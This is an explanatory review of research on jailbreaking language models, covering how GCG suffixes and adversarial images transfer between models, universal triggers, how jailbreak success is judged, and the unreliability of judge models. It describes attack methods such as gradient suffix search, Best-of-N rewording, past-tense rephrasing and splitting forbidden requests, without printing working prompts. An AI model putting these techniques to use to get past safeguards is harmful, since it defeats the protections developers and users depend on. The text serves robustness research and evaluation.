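The attacks transferred partially between models that started from identical weights and had overlapping training data. A judge model's score for harmful and helpful replies rose from about 15 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 87.5 percent on the attacked model. Attacking eight models that closely resembled the target worked much better, but an attacker would rarely have eight near-copies of a closed model.

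Qi and colleagues had reported more transfer a year earlier. An adversarial image built using MiniGPT-4 raised the share of LLaVA's outputs that were toxic from 9.2 to 17.9 percent. But they measured toxic language, which is easier to elicit than a useful answer to a forbidden request.

Text attacks can transfer better than image attacks between the same two models. Rando and colleagues found that images optimised on Chameleon raised the success rate on a version of LLaVA only from 8.8 to 10.0 percent, while the best GCG suffix raised it to 41.3 percent. Another GCG suffix, optimised on more requests, reached only 7.5 percent, so text did not reliably transfer better.

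*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why an attack on a model's input text can carry over to another model, while an attack on its internal representations usually cannot. All language models read the same words, but each represents them internally in its own way.

They illustrate this with two networks that always give the same output. The first converts an input $x$ into a vector $\phi(x)$ and computes the score $w \cdot \phi(x)$. The second stores the same information in a rotated form, $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$, and uses the weights $Q^\top w$ to compensate. Any change to $x$ has the same effect on both networks. But if an attacker adds $\delta$ to the internal vector, the scores change by different amounts:

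$$\text{first network: } w \cdot \delta \qquad\qquad \text{second network: } w \cdot (Q\delta)$$

Suppose $w = (1, 0)$ and $\delta = (0.5, 0)$. The first score rises by 0.5. If $Q$ is a quarter turn, $Q\delta$ is $(0, 0.5)$ and the second score does not change. With a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, the attack typically keeps about 1 percent of its effect, and half the time it moves the score in the wrong direction.

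Experiments with language models fit this account. Gupta and colleagues optimised 80 embedding vectors to jailbreak one model and found that the vectors mostly failed on independently trained models. The same kind of attack did transfer between fine-tuned versions of one Llama 3 model, and those versions had very similar internal representations.

Different models can also read the same pixels, and adversarial images often transfer between ordinary classifiers, so it is less obvious why an image should count as an attack on a model's internal representations. Gupta and colleagues argue that each vision-language model's projector translates images into vectors in its own way. They found that these vectors differed greatly between models, and that attacks transferred when they optimised the vectors directly instead of the pixels.

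Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, made jailbreak images transfer better between models by restricting the image. They required it to keep working when moved, rotated or resized, and penalised abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. They also rewarded replies close in meaning to the target instead of requiring exact words. The resulting images contained shapes resembling letters, which many models learn to recognise.

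They built an image on one model and tested it on others with AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. Its average success rate on four of these models was 57.6 percent, compared with 29.9 percent for an image without the restrictions. This supports the idea that too much freedom hurt transfer. But the attack also reworded the requests, and the new wording alone succeeded 25.5 percent of the time, so the unrestricted image added very little.

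The improvement was smaller on three commercial models, GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. On a set of requests that left out the most harmful ones, the attack raised the average success rate from 20 to 32.3 percent.

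## What may the attacker change, and what counts as success?

If an attacker replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog and the classifier answers "dog", the classifier is correct. An image attack can expose an error only if the altered picture still shows a cat, so researchers limit the changes with a perturbation budget.

A jailbreak needs no limit on how much the attacker changes the input. If a developer trains a model never to give out pancake recipes, any pancake recipe it gives is a failure, whatever the user typed to get it. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe this as a shift from input-dependent constraints, such as the correct label for a picture, to input-independent ones, such as a ban on a reply that applies to every prompt.

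Attackers therefore have more freedom with language models than with image classifiers, but their success is harder to measure because a person or another model has to judge whether a reply is harmful. With an image classifier, a program can check whether the label is wrong.

### The two problems in symbols

Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's label for a picture $x$, and let $o(x)$ be the label that people would give it. For a language model $M$, let $G$ be a forbidden request, and let $J(R, G)$ be True if a judge decides that the reply $R$ fulfils it. The two attackers then face these problems:

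$$\text{image attack:} \quad \text{find } x' \text{ such that } f(x') \neq o(x') \text{ and } \|x' - x\|_p \leq \varepsilon$$

$$\text{jailbreak:} \quad \text{find } x' \text{ such that } J(M(x'), G) = \text{True}$$

Unlike the image problem, which starts from an original picture $x$, the jailbreak problem doesn't include an original input. Searches for an adversarial suffix start from a written request and keep it intact, but only for convenience, since the attacker could rewrite the whole message.

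The budget also lets the image researcher use the stored label of $x$ as $o(x')$, instead of needing someone to look at $x'$ and label it.

"Input-independent" is a slight simplification, because the prompt can still affect whether a reply matters. Rando and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a model to repeat a harmful text that the user supplied. Similarly, if a user pasted in a pancake recipe and asked for a French translation, the reply would contain a recipe, but one the user already had.

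The difference also affects what "robust" means. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, write the usual definition as the largest change that an attacker can cause in the output:

$$\delta^*(x) = \max_{\tilde{x} \in \mathcal{C}(x)} d_{out}\left(f(x), f(\tilde{x})\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{C}(x)$ is the set of inputs the attacker may use in place of $x$, and $d_{out}$ measures how much two outputs differ. For a classifier, $d_{out}$ can be 0 if the labels match and 1 if they differ, so a robust classifier has $\delta^*(x) = 0$.

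If a chatbot's attacker may write anything, $\mathcal{C}(x)$ contains every possible message. A useful chatbot gives very different replies to different messages, so $\delta^*(x)$ would be large even if the chatbot never said anything harmful. The developer wants to rule out certain replies, not to keep the reply the same. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers sometimes use "robustness" to mean stable outputs and sometimes to mean that a model follows its developer's intentions.

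### What happens without a budget

Attacking a classifier is trivial without a limit on how much the input may change. Shayegani and colleagues point out that the attacker could replace the input with a genuine example of the desired label.

Image researchers test their own experiments by letting the attack change the image without limit. If it still fails, the attack is probably faulty, or the defence is hiding the gradient instead of making the classifier more robust. Schwinn and colleagues explain that this check does not work for chat models. Attackers may already write any text they like, and automated attacks still fail on some requests even when the model has no extra defences.

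The check works for classifiers because a classifier that recognises dogs must answer "dog" to some pictures. A language model, however, might have no input that leads to a particular forbidden reply, which is why the failed text attacks on Vicuna were hard to interpret.

A budget also gives image researchers a scale of difficulty. A classifier that withstands changes of 8/255 is more robust than one that withstands only 4/255. According to Beyer and colleagues, researchers have no agreed equivalent for language models, so they usually rank models by how well they resist a collection of existing attacks. That ranking can change whenever someone invents a new attack.

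### Did small budgets match real attackers?

Even in vision, a small pixel budget described few real attackers. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, sorted attackers by what they are free to submit and looked for a realistic case of each kind:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody can detect | None found |
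| A given input with any changes that preserve its content | A pirate crops a boxing broadcast to evade a copyright detector |
| Any input that seems genuine to people | A voicemail message contains a hidden command for a voice assistant |
| Any input that carries certain content | A spammer writes an advertisement that gets past a filter |
| Anything at all | A thief tries to fool the face recognition on a stolen phone |

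Many papers on defences assumed an attacker from the top row. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where the attacker had to keep the changes undetectable, and found no compelling example. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match, for instance, can change the picture visibly, because viewers do not mind an odd border around it.

A popular example in those papers was a stop sign with tiny alterations that would make a self-driving car misread it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Cars need to cope with missing signs anyway, since the wind can blow one over.

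They also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary pictures and waits for a mistake. Many defences against small changes made classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures, and so more vulnerable to this attack.

To show that defending against small changes leaves a network open to other changes, Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence then known for handwritten digits, which Mądry and colleagues had designed to withstand changes of up to 0.3 to each pixel value. Gilmer's team altered only the background, by any amount, and left the digits easy to read. The defended network misclassified every altered picture. In another test, they drew a line across each digit at a random angle, and half the time they needed no more than six tries to cause an error.

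Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the 2018 paper, had helped popularise the pixel budget in 2014. According to the paper, he and his 2014 co-authors had intended it as an easy-to-score toy problem and had hoped that solutions would also work against other attacks. Those solutions mostly failed against other attacks. Goodfellow still disagreed with his 2018 co-authors on some points. He considered small changes useful for basic research, and he argued that the number of inputs a classifier gets wrong usually matters less than whether an attacker can easily find the errors, repeat them and use them against other models.

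The contrast between images and text is therefore partly a contrast between a research benchmark and real attacks, since spammers never had to stay close to an original either.

### Image attacks with no original

Some image researchers dropped the budget in 2018. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, defined an unrestricted adversarial example as any member of the set

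$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{x \in \mathcal{O} : f(x) \neq o(x)\}$$

where $\mathcal{O}$ contains all the pictures that look realistic to people. The usual definition adds the condition that $x$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of a test picture that the classifier gets right.

Song and colleagues trained a generator to produce images of digits, then searched for images that a classifier would misclassify. These images had no originals to take labels from, so five online workers labelled each one, and the majority vote set its label.

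One of the classifiers came with a mathematical guarantee that an attacker who could change each pixel value by at most 0.1 would succeed on no more than 5.8 percent of the digits. The search collected only drawings that this classifier misread, and people recognised 88.8 percent of them as the intended digit. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this did not break the guarantee, which covered only small changes to existing pictures.

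*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest on the same principle. Defenders would build a classifier that answers "bird" or "bicycle" or declines to answer. Attackers could submit any picture, and one confident mistake would defeat the classifier if every human judge agreed on what the picture showed. The first classifier to go undefeated for 90 days would win the main prize. A classifier that always declined would never make a mistake, so the rules also required correct answers on at least 80 percent of a set of ordinary pictures.

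This contest has much in common with jailbreaking. The attacker may submit anything and needs only one failure by the defender, people have to judge the result, and the defender may refuse to answer, but not every time. However, "bird" is a wrong answer only if the picture shows a bicycle. Unrestricted image attacks have no limit on how far the image may be changed, but their success still depends on what the image shows. Jailbreaks have no such limit either, and the rule for judging their success doesn't depend on the input.

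### When stealth matters

How inconspicuous an attack has to be depends on who else will see or hear the input. A user attacking their own chatbot doesn't need to hide the attack, but text planted for a prompt injection may have to look genuine to whoever reads it.

Gilmer and colleagues discuss the same problem for voice assistants. One research group made recordings that people heard as meaningless noise but that devices recognised as commands. A later attack altered a clean recording so slightly that the result was 99 percent similar to the original. Either kind of recording might arouse suspicion, depending on where the device is and who is listening. If nobody is in the room, the attacker does not need to hide the command.

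A program can also restrict the attacker, for example by rejecting messages that look like nonsense. Schwinn and colleagues mention early attacks designed to avoid detection as harmful content or to keep the text fluent, as measured by the probability a language model assigns to it.

These limits require the text to be plausible but, unlike a pixel budget, don't require it to stay close to an earlier version. An attacker could write an entirely new email, as long as the recipient and the filter accepted it.

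### When is a reply a success?

Researchers still have no standard definition of a successful jailbreak, according to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026), a report for the industry group MLCommons. Some studies count any reply without an explicit refusal as a success. Others require a real attempt at the task, or a reply that achieves the harmful goal.

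The choice can change the results considerably. Suppose an attacker tries four times to get a pancake recipe from the model that refuses to give them:

| Reply | No refusal phrase | Attempts the task | Usable recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry, I can't help with recipes." | No | No | No |
| "Sure, here is a pancake recipe! Pancakes make any morning special." | Yes | No | No |
| "Sure, here is a pancake recipe: fry two cups of salt with an egg." | Yes | Yes | No |
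| "Sorry, I shouldn't share this, but mix 200 g of flour, two eggs and 300 ml of milk, then fry." | No | Yes | Yes |

The attack success rate is 50 percent if the researcher counts every reply that lacks a refusal phrase such as "Sorry", 50 percent if the model only has to attempt a recipe, and 25 percent if the recipe has to work. The phrase search is the worst measure because it counts two useless replies and misses the only usable recipe. GCG's target opening begins with "Sure", so GCG can reach its target without getting the attacker a recipe.

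Maple and colleagues give each reply two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for how much practical help it gives. If we assume that making pancakes is harmful, the last reply in the table would get 0 for acceptance and 2 for help, because it expresses disapproval of the request but includes the recipe. The second reply would get 2 for acceptance and 0 for help, a difference that a single yes-or-no verdict would hide.

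### Measuring whether a reply is useful

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) suspected in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that many published success rates were too high. An earlier study had reported a 43 percent success rate against GPT-4 by translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the replies were mostly vague or incoherent.

They built a benchmark called StrongREJECT, with 313 forbidden requests in six categories. They chose requests with answers that a person could check, and left out ones that were impossible to answer or that models would answer without a jailbreak. A judge model reads each reply, decides whether it is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is:

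$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The judge gives the other two ratings from 1 to 5, and the program rescales them to run from 0 to 1. A refusal therefore scores 0, and so does a willing reply with nothing specific or convincing in it. Some useless answers still score well above 0. The salt recipe, for example, would score 0.5 if the judge rated it fully specific but not at all convincing.

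To test the judge, Souly and colleagues collected 1,361 replies to 60 of the requests, using 17 jailbreak methods and four models. One of the models, Dolphin, had no safety training, which ensured that the sample included some truly harmful replies. Five people rated each reply, and the median became the reference score. The table compares several automatic methods with these human ratings:

| Method | Average overestimate | Average error | Rank correlation |
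|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for refusal phrases | 0.484 | 0.580 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 Judge | 0.208 | 0.262 | 0.157 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT, with written instructions | 0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |
| StrongREJECT, small fine-tuned model | −0.023 | 0.084 | 0.900 |

All scores run from 0 to 1, so the phrase search overestimated the average reply by nearly half the scale. The rank correlation measures how closely a method's ranking of the jailbreaks matches people's ranking, from −1 for the reverse order to 1 for the same order. The phrase search has a negative correlation, so it tended to rank the less useful jailbreaks higher.

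One reason for this, Souly and colleagues found, is that jailbreaks that get past refusals often make the model less capable. They gave 37 kinds of jailbroken request to Dolphin, which would have answered without a jailbreak, so any drop in quality had to come from the wording. They also gave GPT-4o 171 harmless multiple-choice questions with the jailbreaks applied. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals tended to produce worse answers.

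A jailbreak must get the model to comply and leave it capable enough to write what the attacker wants, such as a recipe. The second requirement has no close parallel in image classification, where an attacker who wants the label "ostrich" succeeds as soon as the classifier outputs it, however strange the picture.

### How reliable are judge models?

Judge models did well in the StrongREJECT tests, but a later study, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026), found serious problems with them. It ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. The attacks included GCG and a variant that uses a judge's verdicts to guide the search. Another attack, Best-of-N, makes many small random changes to the request and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful.

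The researchers used StrongREJECT's fine-tuned judge to pick out replies that seemed harmful. People then rated 6,642 of these from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as harmful. By the study's counts, only 1,437 of the flagged replies were harmful, or 22 percent. (The paper attaches the percentages to the wrong groups, but it also says that replies became rarer as the harm ratings rose.)

They then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the replies, half of them harmful. The judges did little better than chance on average. For replies to plain requests with no jailbreak, the HarmBench classifier was right 45 percent of the time with Llama-3.1-8B and 58 percent of the time with Gemma-27B. Combining the judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong answer.

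The sample left out every reply that the StrongREJECT judge had rated safe, including the plain refusals that are easiest to recognise, so these low scores do not mean that judges get half of all replies wrong. The share of harmful replies was small even though the human raters counted any attempt to comply as harmful, including instructions that would not work.

Flagged replies matter most in practice, since researchers often count an attack as successful as soon as a judge flags any reply. The more replies an attack produces, the more chances the judge has to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000. If an attack produces 1,000 harmless replies, the chance of at least one false alarm is

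$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

With 10,000 replies, the chance is above 99.9 percent. Best-of-N made up to 10,000 attempts per request in this study.

The researchers corrected for false alarms by multiplying each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people also considered harmful. For example, a reported success rate of 90 percent and a precision of 30 percent would give a corrected rate of 27 percent. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it.

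Average accuracy rose to 70 percent when the researchers kept only the 41 requests on which judges did best. They released these as a separate benchmark, but selecting requests this way may leave out subtler kinds of harm.

Maple and colleagues also found that judge models tended to classify safe replies as unsafe. They tested eight open models with 264 requests, first unaltered and then with eleven jailbreaks. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08 to 18.65 percent, a difference of 7.57 percentage points that they call the resilience gap.

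Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it. The models may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused, or failed to understand the altered requests, or the judges may have made mistakes. Because the judges' error rate was above the target, Maple and colleagues did not publish each model's results for individual types of harm.

### Is the field making progress?

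Rando and colleagues conclude that attacks on language models are "harder to define, solve and evaluate" than the older problems. They warn that researchers could spend another decade without meaningful progress, since a decade of work has not solved even the toy problem of small pixel changes.

They illustrate each difficulty with jailbreaks. Harm has no formal definition, so researchers ask one language model to judge whether another's reply is harmful, which is somewhat circular. Attackers have no meaningful limit on what they may change, and searching through text is inefficient. A defence that filters replies in much the same way as the judge can get a nearly perfect score, even if both miss the same harmful replies. Companies update their closed models without notice, so other researchers may not be able to repeat an experiment.

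The paper also discusses four opposing views:

- **Researchers have moved on to the real problem.** Pixel budgets were always a simplification, and the field could invent similar limits for text if it wanted to. On this view, the work looks harder because it has become more realistic.
- **Jailbreaks may be easier to prevent.** A classifier has to recognise guacamole when it sees it and never mistake a cat for it, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain outputs altogether. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a forbidden request into innocent ones. A user could ask how much milk goes with 200 g of flour, and later ask how hot a frying pan should be.
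- **Several layers of protection may be enough.** Companies can combine safety training with filters and monitoring, so that attacks rarely succeed. Rando and colleagues accept that this protects users, but they object that complicated and secret systems are difficult to test properly.
- **Newer models are already harder to attack.** Rando and colleagues think this may be true of typical attacks but see little improvement against the strongest ones.

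They recommend that each paper state whether it aims to expose a practical danger or to advance scientific understanding. For scientific work, they favour narrow, formally defined problems, which would give researchers a common task as the pixel budget did for image research.

Schwinn and colleagues independently reached similar conclusions and describe the two papers as complementary, but they propose more specific remedies. Researchers could test whether an attack makes a model use particular slurs, which a program can detect without a judge. They could also train a model to reveal a secret key only after a hidden phrase, then test whether an attack can extract the key. The hidden phrase would guarantee that a solution exists, as in the brute-force tests on GPT-2.

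But Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that such simple tasks could miss important weaknesses. People discovered that just putting a harmful request in the past tense could jailbreak most leading models, which automated searches had not revealed. Schwinn and colleagues also mention that chatbot defenders can filter messages and replies by meaning, an advantage that defenders of image classifiers lacked because a classifier outputs only a label.

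Part of Rando and colleagues' argument has weakened. They wrote that manual attacks still outperformed automated ones, but OpenAI's GPT-Red has since beaten human testers in one comparison. That comparison used prompt injections, which Rando and colleagues note often have a clear goal, such as making an assistant send an email. Their argument about definitions and evaluation is stronger, since Maple and colleagues were still reporting problems with both in October 2026.

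### Is a jailbreak an adversarial example?

The answer depends on how one defines an adversarial example. Gilmer and colleagues define it broadly as any input that an attacker has deliberately designed to make a model err. This definition does not require changes to be small, and it covers jailbreaks if giving a forbidden answer counts as an error.

Shayegani and colleagues distinguish attacks on classifiers, which make the model choose a wrong output, from jailbreaks, which make it produce an unsafe one. A jailbroken model's pancake recipe may be excellent and count as a mistake only because it breaks the developer's rule.

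Much of the image literature defines an adversarial example more narrowly, as the result of a small change to an input that the model handles correctly. A long role-playing story does not fit this definition. An adversarial suffix comes closer, because the attacker takes a request that the model correctly refuses and gets it to comply by adding tokens, without changing the request itself. But the suffix does not have to be short, and one of 200 tokens would still count as a jailbreak, just as one of 20 would.

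The broad definition makes more sense for language models because it fits what these attackers do. But a researcher who adopts it still has to decide what the attacker may write and which replies count as failures. For images, the limit on pixel changes and the dataset's labels had largely settled both questions.

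## Does one trigger work on many requests and many models?

Universality and transfer are separate properties, and a trigger can have either one without the other:

| | Model used in the search | Another model |
|---|---|---|
| **Request used in the search** | Ordinary success | Transfer |
| **New request** | Universality | Both together |

GCG has found triggers that work on many new requests to the same model. These triggers have worked much less reliably on other models, and researchers have disagreed about how often they transfer. Researchers had already studied both properties in adversarial examples for images.

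### One perturbation for many images

Most image attacks compute a new perturbation for every picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single pattern $v$ that would change a classifier's label for almost any photograph. The pattern had to meet two conditions:

$$\|v\|_p \leq \xi, \qquad P_{x \sim \mu}\left(f(x + v) \neq f(x)\right) \geq 1 - \delta$$

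Here $f$ is the classifier, $\mu$ is the distribution of natural photographs, $\xi$ is the maximum perturbation size, and $\delta$ is the share of photographs on which the pattern may fail.

Their program builds the pattern by going through a set of photographs one at a time. If the pattern already changes a photograph's label, the program moves on. Otherwise it computes the smallest extra change that would change the label, adds it to the pattern, and brings the pattern back within the budget. It goes through the set several times, until the pattern works on enough photographs.

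Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed each pattern from 10,000 photographs and let it change each pixel value by up to 10 levels out of 255. On 50,000 new photographs, the patterns changed between 77.8 and 93.7 percent of the labels, depending on the network. For GoogLeNet, a pattern computed from only 500 photographs changed the labels of more than 30 percent of new ones. GoogLeNet distinguishes 1,000 classes, so those 500 photographs included no example of at least half of them.

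They then tried each pattern on five other networks, where it changed between 39.2 and 74.0 percent of the labels. They called such patterns "doubly universal", meaning that they work across both images and networks. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* uses "universal" only for working across images, not across models.

### From one image classifier to another

Perturbations made for a single picture can transfer even more often. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) took 100 photographs that five networks all labelled correctly. They altered each photograph to fool one network, then tested it on the others. Between 61 and 95 percent of the altered photographs also fooled the second network, depending on the pair.

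These perturbations were fairly large, with a typical change of about 23 levels per pixel value. Perturbations with a typical change below 2 levels fooled the network they were made for but transferred poorly to others. Perturbations did not always transfer better between networks with similar designs. ResNet-50 misclassified 79 percent of the photographs altered to fool the similar ResNet-101, and 83 percent of those altered to fool VGG-16, which has a different design.

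In all these tests, any wrong label counted as a success. When Liu and colleagues aimed for a particular wrong label, the second network almost never gave it. They got many more targeted attacks to transfer by optimising each picture against several networks at once. Some of the resulting pictures also fooled Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose model and training data they knew nothing about.

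A jailbreak has to produce a particular behaviour, as a targeted attack does, so the high transfer rates of untargeted attacks on images are a poor guide to how well triggers will transfer.

### One trigger for many requests

To find a universal trigger, Zou and colleagues used GCG to lower the total loss over several requests. The search starts with one request and adds the next only when the current trigger works on all the earlier ones. They found this worked better than including every request from the start.

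They used 25 requests in the search and then tested the trigger on 100 new ones. The table shows the percentage of successes:

| Method | Vicuna-7B, search requests | Vicuna-7B, new requests | Llama-2-7B-Chat, search requests | Llama-2-7B-Chat, new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | 96 | 98 | 36 | 35 |
| GCG | 100 | 98 | 88 | 84 |

The triggers worked almost as well on new requests as on the ones used to find them. On Llama 2, the shared trigger did better than triggers built for one request each, which succeeded only 56 percent of the time. The separate searches almost certainly didn't find the best possible triggers, because each could in principle have found the shared one.

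Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, found the same pattern in a larger test. They ran GCG separately for each of 50 requests and tried every resulting trigger on all 50. On Llama 2, the triggers succeeded on their own requests 34 percent of the time, while the best single trigger succeeded on 88 percent of all the requests. The 88 percent figure is inflated because the researchers picked the best trigger after seeing the results. But even the average trigger had a higher success rate across all 50 requests than the triggers had on their own requests.

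Universality also varies by trigger and by request. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) built 100 triggers for each of 100 requests, or 10,000 in total, on each of four open models. Some triggers failed on the request they were built for but worked on others. Some requests were vulnerable to many triggers, and others to few.

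Zou and colleagues' new requests came from AdvBench, the same collection as the old ones. AdvBench is repetitive, with 25 requests that mention a bomb, so a trigger might have worked on a new request only because it resembled an old one. Meade and colleagues checked this by trying triggers on four other collections, which included requests for hate speech and questions about controversial topics. On models aligned by supervised fine-tuning, the triggers worked well on three of the collections and less well on the fourth. The requests were all similar in length, so the triggers might do worse on longer ones.

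A search for a universal trigger can also produce one that makes a model comply with every request but change the subject. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes triggers trained on 25 requests to each of three open models. The triggers for two Qwen models had this flaw, producing text about Marvel characters or fitness tips, and their average harmfulness scores were below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The trigger for Llama-3.1-8B was only moderately effective, but it worked almost as well on new requests, scoring 0.28 compared with 0.29 on the requests used in the search.

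### Transfer to commercial chatbots in 2023

Zou and colleagues built two triggers on the 7B and 13B versions of Vicuna together. They built a third on these models plus two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. They then tried the triggers on 388 new requests to five commercial models, so these tests required both universality and transfer. The table shows the percentage of successes:

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
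|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request with an instruction to start with "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna triggers | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco trigger | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three triggers joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Success with any of these | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

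The last row contains the best-known figures, but the paper gives slightly different ones elsewhere, such as 53.6 percent for GPT-4. The 2.1 percent rate on Claude 2 is about eight of the 388 requests.

Joining the triggers helped on GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4, which more often failed to interpret the longer input and responded with a request for clarification.

Zou and colleagues suggest that the triggers worked so well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies. In vision, attacks transfer especially well between a model and a copy trained to imitate it. Claude's low rates may also be partly due to its chat interface, which seemed to filter some requests before they reached the model.

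### Counting a success if any trigger works

The last row of the table counts a request as a success if at least one of four attempts worked, using the three triggers and the joined version. This can raise the rate a great deal. If each of $k$ attempts succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With four attempts at 30 percent each, this is 76 percent.

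Combining several attempts raises the success rate less when they tend to succeed on the same requests. On GPT-4, three of the four attempts had success rates of 34.5, 29.1 and 24.2 percent. If they had been independent, those three alone would have had a combined rate of about 65 percent. The actual rate for all four was 46.9 percent, so the triggers mostly succeeded on the same requests.

The scoring was more favorable to the attack for PaLM 2. Zou and colleagues collected eight replies from it for each prompt and counted the attack as successful if any reply complied. The attack therefore had up to 32 chances to succeed on each request.

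Counting a request as a success if any of several triggers works makes sense if an attacker can try several and recognise a useful reply. But this rate doesn't measure how well any one trigger transfers, and it rises with the number of attempts. Huang and colleagues tested 50 ordinary GCG triggers built on Llama 3. On GPT-3.5, the best single trigger succeeded on 20 percent of requests, while at least one of the 50 succeeded on 70 percent. On GPT-4o, both rates were 2 percent.

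### Why longer searches reduced transfer

Zou and colleagues also measured how transfer changed during a search on four models. In the first half of the search, the loss fell sharply and the trigger became more successful against commercial models. In the second half, the loss fell only slightly and transfer got worse.

They interpret this as a sign of overfitting. The search keeps any change to the trigger that lowers the loss on the models it is attacking, whether or not the change helps against other models. Early changes probably exploit weaknesses that many models share, while later ones may exploit details specific to the attacked models. The loss doesn't show when this happens, so the attacker would have to test the trigger on other models to know when to stop.

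### Tests on thirteen open models

Meade and colleagues set out to check how widely GCG triggers transfer. They released the first version of their study in 2024, and the final version appeared in 2025 as *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, by Meade, Patel and Reddy. They rebuilt triggers on the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models and tried them on 13 open models. Llama-Guard, a judge model from Meta, decided which replies were harmful. Their measure subtracts the success rate without a trigger:

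$$\Delta\text{ASR} = \max\left(0,\; \text{ASR}_{\text{with trigger}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{without trigger}}\right)$$

For example, Koala-7B gave harmful answers to 32 percent of the AdvBench requests when no trigger was added. If a trigger raised this to 60 percent, $\Delta\text{ASR}$ would be 28 percentage points.

Developers had used preference optimisation to train six of the models for safety, two each from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families. The average $\Delta\text{ASR}$ was close to zero on all six, and the 2024 version reports exactly zero for three of them. The triggers did transfer to some other models, including MPT-7B-Chat and Koala-7B. Meade and colleagues tested each trigger on the same 25 requests they had used to build it, so the low rates reflect a failure to transfer between models rather than to new requests.

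Triggers built on preference-trained models did not transfer reliably either, even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. The failure from 13B to 7B is less surprising than the failure from 7B to 13B, because triggers built on the 13B model raised even that model's rate of harmful replies by only 4 percentage points on average.

Models aligned only by supervised fine-tuning were much easier to attack directly. After 100 rounds of GCG, their $\Delta\text{ASR}$ was at least 40 points, while it was still zero for Llama-2-7B-Chat and one of the Starling models. Meade and colleagues also trained a model to imitate Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies. Without a trigger, the new model gave harmful answers to only 0.2 percent of unsafe requests, nearly matching the original. But GCG quickly found triggers for it, so learning to refuse had not made it resistant to triggers.

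This does not prove that preference optimisation itself makes models resistant. In the closest comparison, Meade and colleagues trained two versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with DPO. GCG broke both about equally quickly. They suggest that the DPO version may have been too small or trained on too little data. The more resistant models also differed in other ways, since the developers of several had hired people to look for weaknesses.

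### What explains the disagreement

The two studies differ in their models, requests, judges and length of search. To find out which differences mattered, Meade and colleagues repeated part of the original experiment with random AdvBench requests, 500 rounds of search and the original phrase-matching test. They tried the triggers on 388 new requests and, like Zou and colleagues, reported results for the best of three triggers. Their results for Vicuna, Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B-Chat were similar to the original ones. No trigger transferred to Llama-2-7B-Chat, but Zou and colleagues had not reported whether theirs did.

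This replication rules out several explanations for the failure on Llama 2:

- **The judge.** Phrase matching usually gives higher success rates than a judge model. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, scored direct GCG attacks on a small Qwen model both ways and got 93.3 percent with phrases and 62.6 percent with GPT-4o as the judge. Yet even phrase matching found no transfer to Llama 2.
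- **The subtraction.** Llama 2 gave no harmful answers without a trigger, so there was nothing to subtract. The subtraction would also have made little difference to the GPT-3.5 result, which would fall from 86.6 to 84.8 percent.
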